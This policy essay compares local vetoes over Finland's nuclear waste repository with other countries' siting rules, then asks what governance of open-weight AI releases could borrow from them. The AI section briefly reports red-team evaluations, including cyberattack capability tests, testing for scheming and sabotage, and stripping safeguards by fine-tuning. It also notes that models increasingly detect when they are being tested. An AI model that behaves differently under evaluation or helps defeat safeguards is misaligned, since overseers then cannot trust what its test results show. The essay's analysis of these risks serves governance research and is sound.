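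TVO earned some trust by running its reactors well for decades. That record is evidence of competence and honesty, but not of how copper and clay will behave over 100,000 years. On that question residents had to trust people who had examined the evidence, so it matters whether anyone would have noticed if that trust was misplaced. In Finland, STUK and the specialists it hired did most of the checking. The specialists found weaknesses in Posiva's work, but they were STUK's choice, and neither Eurajoki nor local opponents had public money to hire others. Finland also benefited from Swedish critics of the copper canister, whose objections made SKB produce more evidence.

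## When should a local veto apply, and should anyone be able to override it?

Eurajoki's council could have stopped the repository in 2000 and nobody could have overruled it, but it had to decide early and could decide only once. Other countries ask the host later, give the veto to a state or canton, or let the national parliament override a refusal. Under Finland's 2026 Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the host municipality will decide later than Eurajoki did, and Parliament will no longer vote.

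### The order of steps in the 2026 Act

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant or a repository will still first apply for a decision in principle. Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), which contains the Act as the Finnish Parliament passed it, leaves this decision to the Government alone. The Government weighs the need for the project, its expected effects, its risks, its schedule and the competence of the companies involved. It then sends a report to Parliament, which can debate the report but can't annul the decision.

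If the project consists only of power plants with a combined heat output of up to 50 megawatts, a little over 1% of Olkiluoto 3's heat output, the ministry decides instead. Critics saw this as a loss of political control, although the 1987 Act did not require a decision in principle for such small plants.

| | 1987 Act | 2026 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the decision in principle | Government | Government, or the ministry for the smallest plants |
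| Parliament's role | Can annul the decision | Receives a report |
| Site | Named in the application | Can stay open |
| Safety at this stage | A known obstacle bars approval | Risks are one factor among several |
| EIA | Before the decision in principle | Before the construction licence application |
| Host municipality's approval | Before the decision in principle | Before the construction licence application |
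| Deadline for the construction licence application | Optional | Compulsory, with one extension of up to two years |

The change to the safety test has had less attention than the loss of Parliament's vote. The 1987 Act, by design, kept safety out of the weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and the new Act puts risk into it. The ministry will still ask STUK for an opinion, and the Government still can't license an unsafe facility later. But a decision in principle will no longer imply that the regulator has looked for obstacles and found none.

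Under section 305, the ministry can take up a company's application for a construction licence only after the host municipality has stated that it favours the facility, the company has finished the EIA, and STUK has assessed the site and the general concept of the facility. Councillors can therefore read the EIA and STUK's assessments before they vote, although the Act does not require them to wait for these documents. They will not have STUK's review of the detailed design, which comes after the application.

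The Government's bill left it unclear whether a company could complete the EIA after applying, so a council might have had to approve a facility before anyone had assessed its effects. Ympäristövaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto YmVL 16/2026 vp* (2026), the opinion of Parliament's Environment Committee, proposed requiring companies to finish the EIA before applying, and Parliament agreed.

The new veto is also broader than the old one in one respect. The 1987 Act tied it to the decision in principle, so a municipality had no veto over smaller facilities that did not need such a decision. Section 305 covers every kind of nuclear facility. (It does not cover plants that extract uranium or thorium from ore, which the Act treats separately.)

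After this point the municipality gets no second veto. The ministry will ask for the municipality's opinion on the construction and operating licences, and the municipality may appeal to a court against a construction licence. It also keeps control over land use. Parliament's Commerce Committee (Talousvaliokunta) pointed out in its report on the bill, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), that a municipality can stop a facility by refusing to draw up a land-use plan for it.

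If the new order had applied to Posiva and the company had kept to the same timetable, Eurajoki's council would have had to approve the repository by December 2012, when Posiva applied for the construction licence, instead of in January 2000. The council could have read Posiva's full safety case, but not STUK's verdict on it, which came in 2015. But Posiva would already have spent eight years digging at Olkiluoto before the council's deadline.

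### What happens to existing facilities

Existing licences and decisions in principle stay in force, so Posiva does not have to ask Eurajoki again. Facilities already licensed must adapt their organisation and management to the new rules by the end of 2032. Section 476 exempts a company from needing municipal approval if it holds a decision in principle under the old law and applies for a construction licence under the new one. This is reasonable, because the municipality will have approved the project before the old decision.

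Eurajoki would have less control over an enlargement of the repository. Under the 1987 Act, Posiva needed a new decision in principle, and therefore the council's approval, to bury more fuel than earlier decisions covered. Section 314 of the new Act treats an increase in the amount of waste as a change to an existing licence, and the conditions it refers to do not include municipal approval. The ministry would only have to ask for an opinion.

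If the Government reads the section this way, Eurajoki has lost its veto over a larger repository and would have to rely on its planning powers. A big extension might instead count as a new facility, and section 305 would then apply. Posiva has no pressing reason to test this, since its licence already covers 6,500 tonnes, but the question could matter a great deal if Finland builds more reactors.

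### Why the Government wanted a later vote

The Government wrote the new Act mainly with new reactors in mind. Several companies want to build small modular reactors, produced in series at a factory, near towns that need heat. Under the 1987 Act, a company had to choose a site and carry out an EIA before it knew whether the Government supported the project. Under the new Act, it could get a single decision in principle for several identical reactors and choose the sites later. The Commerce Committee expected this to lower the cost of the early stages and make Finland more attractive to investors.

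The Environment Committee also objected to Parliament's vote on legal grounds. When Parliament left a decision in principle in force, it was in effect making an administrative decision about one company's application. The application became part of what Parliament had approved, so it was unclear how far the company could depart from it later. A more general decision by the Government avoids this problem. The problem seems real for reactors, whose designs change a lot during planning, but it was smaller for the repository. Posiva refined the repository's design considerably after 1999 and went back to Parliament only when it wanted room for more fuel.

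Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee found the new procedure compatible with the constitution's division of power between Parliament and the Government. The new procedure was never likely to fail on this point. The committee recalled in its opinion, published by Eduskunta, that the old procedure had been constitutionally unusual and that Parliament had needed a special enactment to give itself the vote in 1987. The committee's finding means that Parliament was free to give up the vote, but it does not settle whether Parliament should have done so.

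STUK did not object on safety grounds. It told the ministry in August 2025 that the draft kept the requirements essential to a high level of safety while reducing the number of things that needed STUK's approval.

The argument for flexibility about the site is good for reactors but poor for repositories. A factory-built reactor is much the same wherever it goes, so the Government can sensibly decide whether Finland needs it before a site is chosen. A repository's safety depends on the rock at its site, and people argue mostly about which municipality should host it. A decision in principle for a repository without a site would settle little, because the law already requires Finland to bury its waste.

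### What the critics asked for

The municipalities that know most about nuclear facilities wanted to keep the early veto. Eurajoki (Eurajoen kunta, 2025) demanded that companies name their intended sites when they apply for a decision in principle, and that every municipality on the list be in favour. The City of Loviisa (Loviisan kaupunki) supported Eurajoki, at least where the site is known. Neither municipality opposed nuclear power, and Loviisa called the reform necessary and well prepared.

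Kuntaliitto's *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi ydinenergialaiksi ja eräiksi siihen liittyviksi laeiksi* (2025), the statement of the Association of Finnish Municipalities, proposed a compromise that would require municipal approval at the licensing stage in every case, and also at the first step if the company already had a tentative site. Makers of small reactors could still have chosen towns later, but a company with one obvious location could not have postponed the local vote. The proposal would also have given companies a reason to conceal that they had a site in mind.

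The municipalities lost this argument but won two others. The 2025 draft required their approval only for facilities that the Government licenses. The final Act extends this requirement to facilities that STUK licenses. It also gives the host municipality an explicit right of appeal, which the association had asked for.

In Parliament, the fullest case for the old procedure came in a dissent by Oras Tynkkynen, the Green member of the Commerce Committee, who supported most of the reform. He argued that large reactors affect the country for decades, so the body that represents the whole country should be responsible for them. Parliament would have to deal with the Government's report anyway, he said, so a vote would hardly slow anything down. He also warned that an environmental impact assessment done after the decision in principle may come too late to change the project.

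His point about delay is convincing. Removing the vote saves little time, but it eliminates the risk that Parliament will reject a project, as it rejected a reactor in 1993. A company planning to spend billions presumably cares more about that risk than about a few weeks of committee work.

According to Riksdagen's *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd* (2026), the transcript of the debate on 11 June 2026, Tynkkynen told Parliament that the first step should still require the municipality's support, STUK's preliminary safety assessment and an EIA. His written amendments would have added the EIA, but they would have required the ministry only to ask for the municipality's opinion at that stage, rather than obtain its support. Johannes Yrttiaho of the Left Alliance wanted to reject the whole bill, which he thought served the energy companies at the expense of democracy.

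Parliament passed the bill by 126 votes to 61 (Eduskunta, 2026). The result is poor evidence of members' views on municipal vetoes, because the committee had also removed a ban on nuclear explosives from the bill, and much of the debate was about that change.

### Four other designs

| Country | Who can refuse | When | Who can override | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland, 1987 Act | Host municipality | Before the decision in principle | Nobody, unless Parliament changes the law | Repository has an operating licence |
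| Sweden | Host municipality | After the main reviews, before the Government's permission | Government, in narrow circumstances | Under construction |
| United States | State | After the President has recommended a site | Congress, by simple majority | Project stalled |
| Switzerland, before 2005 | Canton | Before underground exploration | Nobody | Project abandoned |
| Switzerland, since 2005 | Nobody locally | – | – | Site proposed, no licence yet |
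| Canada | Municipality and First Nation | Before the final choice of site | No legal veto to override | Site chosen, no licence yet |

In Sweden, the waste company SKB applied in March 2011 to build a repository at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. Under chapter 17 of the Environmental Code, the Government could permit it only if the municipal council approved. The council voted 38 to 7 in favour on 13 October 2020, more than nine years after the application. By then, the environmental court had heard the dispute over the copper canisters, and Östhammar had cancelled a local referendum planned for March 2018 because the court had just asked for more evidence.

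The Code also let the Government permit a nuclear waste facility against the council's wishes if the facility was exceptionally important to the nation. The Government could not do so if another site was more suitable, or if another municipality had a suitable site and would probably accept the facility. The Government never had to use this exception for the repository.

In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let a state's governor or legislature object to a repository within 60 days of the President's recommendation. The objection stood unless both houses of Congress passed a resolution approving the site within 90 days of session. The Department of Energy was comparing several sites until 1987, when Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, objected on 8 April 2002. The House of Representatives overrode him by 306 votes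 to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39, and President Bush signed the resolution in July.

After Congress overrode its veto, Nevada kept fighting in the courts, through its control of water rights, and in Congress, where its senator Harry Reid became majority leader in 2007. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress then stopped funding the project. In 2015 the nuclear regulator's staff found that the design met most of the safety requirements, but that the department still lacked the land and water rights it needed.

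The Swiss waste organisations wanted to bury low-level and intermediate-level waste at Wellenberg, in the canton of Nidwalden. The host municipality, Wolfenschiessen, was in favour, but the canton controlled the use of its subsurface. The canton's voters refused permission narrowly in 1995 and more clearly in 2002, when the vote was only on an exploratory tunnel. The organisations then gave up the site.

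The federal parliament then removed the cantonal veto in the Nuclear Energy Act of 2003, which took effect in 2005. Article 44 requires the federal authorities to involve the host canton and its neighbours and take account of their concerns, as long as this does not restrict the project disproportionately. The federal government and parliament decide, and citizens can demand a national referendum. The waste organisation Nagra proposed a site north of Zurich in 2022 and applied for a general licence in 2024.

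Canada's Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002 does not give host communities a veto. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the nuclear companies set up under that Act, promised to build only where it found informed and willing hosts. In 2010 it invited communities to come forward, and 22 did. In July 2024 the council of Ignace, a small town in north-western Ontario, declared itself willing after 77% of participants in a poll were in favour. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted that November to go ahead with detailed studies of the site, and ten days later the NWMO announced that it had chosen the area.

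The First Nation said it had agreed to further study, not to the repository. According to the NWMO's announcement of 28 November 2024, the project must still pass the Nation's own assessment and approval process as well as the federal ones. In effect, the Nation will have at least two chances to refuse. These rest on promises and agreements rather than a statutory veto, so they are less certain than Eurajoki's single legal right to refuse.

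### Who counts as the host?

The Swiss and American cases show how much can depend on who holds the veto. At Wellenberg, the municipality accepted the repository but the canton rejected it. Nevada has opposed Yucca Mountain for decades, but Nye County, where the mountain is, wrote to the Energy Secretary in 2012 consenting to host the repository. If Switzerland and the United States had used Finland's rule, both projects might have gone ahead.

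The veto could reasonably belong to a unit larger than the host municipality, because people across the region bear some of the risk and stigma while the jobs and payments go mostly to the host. Eurajoki's neighbours had no veto and received little of the property tax. A larger unit also depends less on one employer, so it can refuse more easily.

But the larger the unit, the more of its voters gain nothing from approval. Most of Nidwalden's voters did not live in Wolfenschiessen, and for most people in Las Vegas a repository about 150 kilometres away offered some risk and almost no income. Such voters can refuse without losing anything, so their refusal is freer than Eurajoki's consent was, but it is weaker evidence of whether the project is fair to the people next to it.

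Canada tried to avoid the problem by asking two communities, but the boundary was still disputed. The site is roughly 40 kilometres from Ignace and outside its municipal limits. Eagle Lake First Nation, which also considers itself a host, went to court because the NWMO had not asked for its consent. Any rule will leave someone just outside the boundary. It seems better to set the boundary before choosing a site, as Finland and Sweden did.

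### Early, late or repeated consent

The great advantage of an early vote is that the council can refuse when the company has spent little and can still go elsewhere, and before residents have lived for twenty years with a project they dislike. The disadvantage is that the council votes when it knows least about the project, as Eurajoki's did.

A council that votes late knows more but finds it harder to refuse. Östhammar's council knew far more than Eurajoki's, but by 2020 SKB had worked at Forsmark for about 18 years. Few councillors will find it easy to end a project of that size, and by then some of their voters work for it.

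Timing also changes who has more bargaining power. Suppose a company could use either of two equally good sites. Before it has spent anything, a council that asks for much more than its rival will lose the project. Once the company has spent €300 million at one site on studies and tunnels that it would have to repeat at the other, the first site's council could in theory ask for almost €300 million more, and the company would still do better to stay. Eurajoki bargained early, while Loviisa was still an alternative, and settled for an old people's home.

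The 2026 Act therefore gives future host municipalities more information and more leverage than Eurajoki had. This seems to conflict with the Government's aim of reducing risk for investors, since a company can now lose a project to one council vote after paying for the EIA and STUK's reviews. Companies will probably sound out councils early and informally, partly because they need a local plan. The risk is that they and the councils then reach the real agreement in private talks like those at Vuojoki, years before the public vote.

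The objection to holding more than one vote is that councils change their minds, as Eurajoki's did on disposal between 1993 and 1994. If a project needs a favourable council at several dates over twenty years, chance will decide some of the results, and no company will want to invest. But the same reversal also counts against relying on a single vote, because the result then depends on the year the vote is held.

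Sweden reached a workable compromise without writing it into law. SKB left Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997 after losing local referendums, although neither was binding. Municipalities could withdraw easily at the start, and Östhammar still had a binding vote near the end. The arrangement depended on SKB keeping its word, but SKB had good reason to, since it knew the council would vote again.

Another possibility is to reopen consent only under a specific condition. Section 314 of Finland's new Act already lets the authorities change a licence if the danger turns out to differ substantially from the original estimate. Parliament could have given the host municipality a new vote in the same circumstances, at least until the first canister is buried. This would protect residents if later research revealed a risk that the regulator tolerates but they do not. The company would face a second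 vote only if its estimates had been badly wrong. It would be hard to decide who judges whether the condition has been met, since STUK might hesitate to make a finding that could end the project.

### Should anyone be able to override a refusal?

The argument for an override is that the waste already exists. If every municipality refuses, the fuel stays in stores beside the reactors, in municipalities that may never have agreed to keep it permanently. A council of 27 people would then decide for the whole country and for later generations, who would have to look after the stores.

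This is a strong argument for an override of last resort, which is roughly what Sweden adopted. The Swedish Government could override a veto only if no other suitable municipality was likely to accept the facility. SKB therefore had to look for a willing host first, and the Government could not overrule a municipality just because its preferred site was cheaper or more convenient.

The American override had no such limit. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Nevada, so the other 49 states no longer feared being chosen and had an obvious interest in overriding Nevada's veto. Nevada had two of the 100 senators and, in 2002, two of the 435 representatives. A veto that a simple majority can override protects a state only if many other states fear they could be next.

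Finland could override a municipality's veto only if Parliament changed the law, and members from other municipalities would then have to vote for a rule that might later apply to their own. That option is probably sufficient for a country that has found a willing host. The absolute veto would have looked much less wise if Finland had searched for decades without finding one.

An override may affect the negotiations even if nobody uses it. A council that expects the Government to overrule it has a reason to take whatever money is on offer. Some of Eurajoki's councillors made this argument in the 1990s, although the law gave the Government no such power. Narrowing the override reduces this effect but does not remove it.

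### Does a veto make it easier to find a site?

At first sight, the cases suggest that a local veto helps a country find a repository site. Finland, Sweden and Canada let local communities refuse, and all three have a site with willing hosts. The United States overrode a refusal and has no repository for its spent fuel.

This may be because a company that can't force a municipality has to look for a willing one, as TVO did in 1986 and SKB did after Storuman and Malå voted no. Residents who know they can refuse may also be more likely to allow the first studies. In Nevada, Congress chose the site before anyone asked the state, so the state could influence the project only by opposing it.

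But five countries are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. Residents of Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived beside reactors for decades, whereas Nevada has no nuclear power plant and people there remember nuclear weapons tests. Finns and Swedes also trust their regulators more than most people trust theirs. The causation may also be reversed, because a government that expects to find a willing host gives up little by granting a veto.

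Canada is the more useful case because Ignace has never had a reactor, so familiarity with one can't explain its consent. But Ignace's economy had struggled since local mines closed, so money may explain much of that consent. The NWMO also hasn't started building, and the First Nation may still refuse.

Some repository projects have also advanced without a local veto. In Switzerland, a veto stopped the Wellenberg project, and the search for a site has gone further since parliament abolished the veto, although Nagra still has to win over parliament and possibly the voters. The United States has buried long-lived waste from nuclear weapons production in New Mexico since 1999, although Congress gave the state no veto over the repository. The nearest town, Carlsbad, wanted the project. Local support may therefore matter more than the legal right to withhold it, and a veto may help mainly by making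 companies and governments find out early whether they have that support.

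## What could irreversible AI decisions borrow from the procedure?

When a developer publishes the weights of an AI model, it gives away the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it, change it and pass it on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall the weights afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. An open-weight release is more final than burying fuel at Olkiluoto, because Finland could still mine its canisters out.

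No published work seems to compare such releases with the siting of nuclear waste. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, but waste siting is not one of the review's categories. Applying the Finnish procedure to AI is therefore an untested inference. The nearest proposal may be *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which argues for binding vetoes over AI but takes its examples from non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls.

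### Eleven days in July 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put the model within one generation of the best US models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot itself had announced the release date.

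In Finnish terms, Moonshot was the applicant. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, did roughly what STUK did in its preliminary safety assessment. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, four days before the release, describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the strongest US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two bodies concluded that K3 could attack small, badly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

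Whether this finding would have counted as an obstacle under Finnish law depends on the question being asked. It counts against release if the question is whether the model can cause serious harm once anyone can use it. The answer is less clear if the question is whether the model adds to existing dangers. Four closed models had already completed the same attack, but their owners can cut off a user who misuses them. Nobody had settled beforehand which question mattered, whereas STUK had the Government's 1999 safety rules to work with.

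The review also covered only cyberattacks, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes UK AISI's plan to run its standard comparison of K3 with closed models once the weights were public. That fuller test would come after the weights had been irreversibly released, whereas STUK did its fullest reviews before the irreversible step in Finland.

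| Role in Finland | Who fills it for open weights today | Who could fill it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant (Posiva) | The developer | The developer |
| Safety reviewer (STUK) | Government institutes and testers the developer invites, who can only advise | A regulator that can demand tests and postpone a release |
| Judges of the overall interest of society (Government and Parliament) | In practice, the developer | The government and legislature of the developer's country |
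| Holder of a veto because it bears the risk (Eurajoki's council) | Nobody | No obvious body |

### Who decides now

Developers currently decide for themselves whether and how to release a model's weights, some more carefully than others. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, jointly produced a framework (Tse et al.) that sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights last.

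*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the US company Thinking Machines, describes a similar process. Before the company released its Inkling models, four outside organisations tested them. FAR.AI, for instance, checked whether the models would help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, since users could do the same. It found no material risk beyond that from existing open models and released the models.

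This was a serious review of models that were not at the frontier. But Thinking Machines chose the testers, judged the evidence and made the decision. It also says it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next, whereas Posiva knew before it applied what dose limit it had to meet.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials have no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House completed the testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for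 testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders can't tell which models it covers. Finnish law, by contrast, required Posiva to send every household in Eurajoki an overview of its project.

The European Union has more formal power. As Tse and colleagues explain, developers of open models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to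 publish weights. The AI Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to recall a model, which can work for a hosted service but not for files people have already copied.

China, where most of the capable open-weight models come from, has not settled its policy on them. In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping encouraged openness and also called for security and control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*).

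Governments can act against closed models. The US Commerce Department decided to ban Anthropic's Fable 5 and later reversed the decision. The United States lost a good deal of trust abroad as a result, according to an article in Lawfare. Still, the department could decide on a ban and then undo it, which no government can do once people around the world have copied a model's weights.

### Local votes on data centres

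Some communities have a veto over part of the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

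CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), described all 41 ballot measures as restrictions. But Bonatesta counts 27 approved measures against data centres and 13 rejected measures in favour of them. The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. At least nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

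Some of the measures resemble parts of the Finnish procedure. Bonatesta reports that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over 500,000 gallons of water daily. Perry, also in Ohio, requires developers of the largest data centres to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Voters in Ashville rejected the outline terms for the village's negotiations with a data centre company, whereas Eurajoki's residents never had a direct vote on the Vuojoki talks.

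But these vetoes cover a data centre's local effects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about water, electricity, land, noise and the local grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses anger over utility costs and pollution. A town can refuse the building, but the company can train the same model elsewhere, and the town's hospital will be just as exposed to cyberattacks that use the model. If enough towns refused, computing would become scarcer and AI development might slow. That would affect harmless and dangerous models alike, and would do nothing about models whose weights are already public.

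### Who could hold a veto over a release?

*A social license for nuclear technologies* (2020) argues that communities should always have a veto over hosting nuclear waste, and that having several possible sites shows them that they have a real choice. Neither idea fits a published AI model well, because the model has no site, and a community that refuses it will still be exposed to it if someone else releases it.

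A national parliament could hold the veto, which would at least give the decision to elected representatives. But Moonshot's choice affected hospitals in Ohio and banks in Finland, and neither Americans nor Finns vote in China. Giving every affected country a veto would make agreement too hard to reach. If each of the EU's 27 member states had an independent 95% chance of agreeing to a release, all of them would agree only about 25% of the time.

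Another option is a panel of citizens chosen by lot, who would hear experts from both sides. AI companies have tried milder forms of public participation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The exercise showed that ordinary people can contribute to such questions, but it covered how a model should behave, not whether to release it, and the company remained free to ignore the answer. A citizens' panel with a binding vote would go much further, though it would still represent only one country.

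For cyberattacks, the most concentrated risk probably falls on the people who run hospitals, power grids and widely used software. They could have a right to delay a model's release for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while they repair weaknesses it has found. A permanent veto would be harder to justify, because they would be blamed for a successful attack but gain little from the model's benefits, so they might never agree. Staged releases already give some defenders early access, and a right to delay would also give them a say in when the next stage begins. It wouldn't amount to consent from everyone affected, and it wouldn't help much with biological risks, where everyone is a potential victim.

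### What could carry over

Finland's separation of the safety assessment from the political decision seems worth borrowing, though only in part. Tse and colleagues advise developers to weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit, and they expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model. A company that badly wants to release a model can therefore persuade itself that the benefits are large enough to justify the risk. Under a Finnish arrangement, an independent reviewer would estimate the harm people could do by misusing the weights. The elected body would then decide whether release was in the overall interest of society, but it could not revise the estimate because the economy needed the model.

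Finnish law goes further by making safety a precondition that no benefit can outweigh. That works for a repository because regulators had agreed on a dose limit. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Until somebody does, elected politicians will have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept, as they do with road traffic.

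The common substitute for a fixed limit is *marginal risk*, the amount a release adds to the risk from models and other tools that people already have. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can go wrong over many decisions, because small increases add up. Suppose each release raises the total risk by 5%. Each might look acceptable alone, but after 14 releases the risk would have nearly doubled. A legislature could therefore set a ceiling on total risk and review it every year.

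Finland's first approval was limited to about 4,000 tonnes and would have expired after 15 years without a licence application. A first approval for an AI model could likewise allow only hosted access, for a limited number of users and perhaps six months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and on the context. Thinking Machines suggests a useful intermediate stage, in which users can retrain the model on the company's computers but can't download the weights, so the company can still monitor them and revoke their access.

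An expiry date would matter more for AI decisions than it did in Finland, because evidence about a model goes out of date quickly. Someone may find a better way to retrain the model or connect it to new tools, so a test from January may understate what the same weights can do in July. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, the tools or the form of release change materially. An expiry date would also cover changes outside the company that nobody thought to report.

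A developer could also adopt an equivalent of the tonnage cap by publishing a smaller model, or one that never learned the most dangerous material. Studies cited by Tse and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data resist later harmful training much better than models that developers try to correct afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But filtering can't stop people from giving the model dangerous documents to work with. Researchers have also put selected abilities into separate modules that a developer could leave out of the release, but so far only at small scale.

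The standard of proof could rise at each stage, as it did for Posiva. Before hosted access, it might be enough for reviewers to know of no serious obstacle, because the developer can still switch the model off. Before publication, the developer should have to show that the risk is below a set level. Hatz describes a proposal of this kind by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, who call it "affirmative safety" and took the idea from modern nuclear regulation.

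*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments that a developer could make in such a safety case, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would prevent one, and that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. Publishing the weights undermines the last two, because outsiders can remove the controls and retrain the model. That mostly leaves the inability argument, which reviewers would have to test on a version of the model without safeguards, as Thinking Machines did. A highly capable model may well fail such a test, in which case a strict procedure would often end in refusal.

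Finland's funding arrangement is harder to apply to AI. Its power companies paid into a fund based on the estimated cost of handling a known quantity of fuel, and nobody can estimate the cost of misuse of a published model nearly as well. Hatz mentions a proposal by Trout to borrow from nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible, caps the liability and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Insurance would compensate victims without anyone needing to predict the total, and premiums would give developers a reason to be careful. But insurance would be a heavy expense for a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing from most copies. A smaller fund for predictable costs, such as repairing the software weaknesses that a new model exposes, seems more practical.

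Finland bans expensive commitments before Parliament votes. An AI company could similarly be required to get political approval before it spends money on training. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, so politicians would know even less than Eurajoki's council did. An early vote could reasonably approve the training plan and the hosted stage, but it should leave open whether to publish the weights.

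### What does not carry over

Both decisions are practically permanent. In both, the applicant knows more than anyone else and the public has to rely on experts, but the differences are larger than these similarities.

| | Repository at Olkiluoto | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | Possible by mining, at great cost | Impossible once people have copies |
| Location of the risk | Mostly around one island | Anywhere that users of the model can reach |
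| Result of a refusal | The fuel still needs a place | The developer keeps the weights and can publish later |
| Who can go ahead alone | Nobody | Any developer with a capable model |
| What could defeat the safety case | Corrosion, ice ages, faulty work | People who try to defeat it |
| Testing | A full test would take 100,000 years | Reviewers can attack the real model within days |
| Time to decide | Decades | Days to months |

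Testing is the only row in which AI has a clear advantage. Reviewers can remove a model's safeguards, attack it thousands of times and examine the results, which nobody can do with a sealed repository. The tests are still incomplete, because some members of the public have more time, money or ingenuity than the reviewers, and because models have become better at detecting when they are being tested.

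Adversaries also limit the assurance a safety case can give for AI, because they search for weak points and natural processes like groundwater flow do not. According to Tse and colleagues, training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has let researchers defeat leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. A skilled team that strips a model's safeguards can then publish the altered version for people who couldn't have done the work themselves.

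Refusal also has different consequences for an AI model. Finland's spent fuel already existed, which was the best argument for eventually overriding a municipality. An unpublished model creates no comparable problem, although the company has to guard it against theft. Because the company can publish later but cannot withdraw a release, there is a case for waiting whenever the evidence is poor, even though people go without the model's benefits in the meantime.

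The number of possible decision-makers may be the greatest difference. Finland's project needed all four conditions to hold, so one refusal could stop it, whereas a single developer can make a dangerous capability public by releasing a model's weights. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of publishing an equally dangerous model, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if all the developers mean well, the one that most underestimates the danger tends to decide for everyone.

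### Legitimate consent or a barrier to competitors?

People who may suffer from an AI release currently have no say in it. A consent procedure, in which elected representatives decide publicly on the basis of an independent review, would give them at least an indirect one. It could also help developers, because a company that publishes on its own authority has nobody to share the blame with if something goes wrong. Broad consent could also make an approval more durable. Finland's approval of the repository lasted through 25 years of changing governments, partly because every body with a claim to be consulted had agreed.

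But Finland had some advantages that a new procedure would lack. Residents could judge TVO by its two decades of running reactors nearby, and STUK had long experience as a regulator, whereas UK AISI has existed only since 2023. A vote alone would not create the trust that comes from such a record, and a badly informed vote might discredit the procedure.

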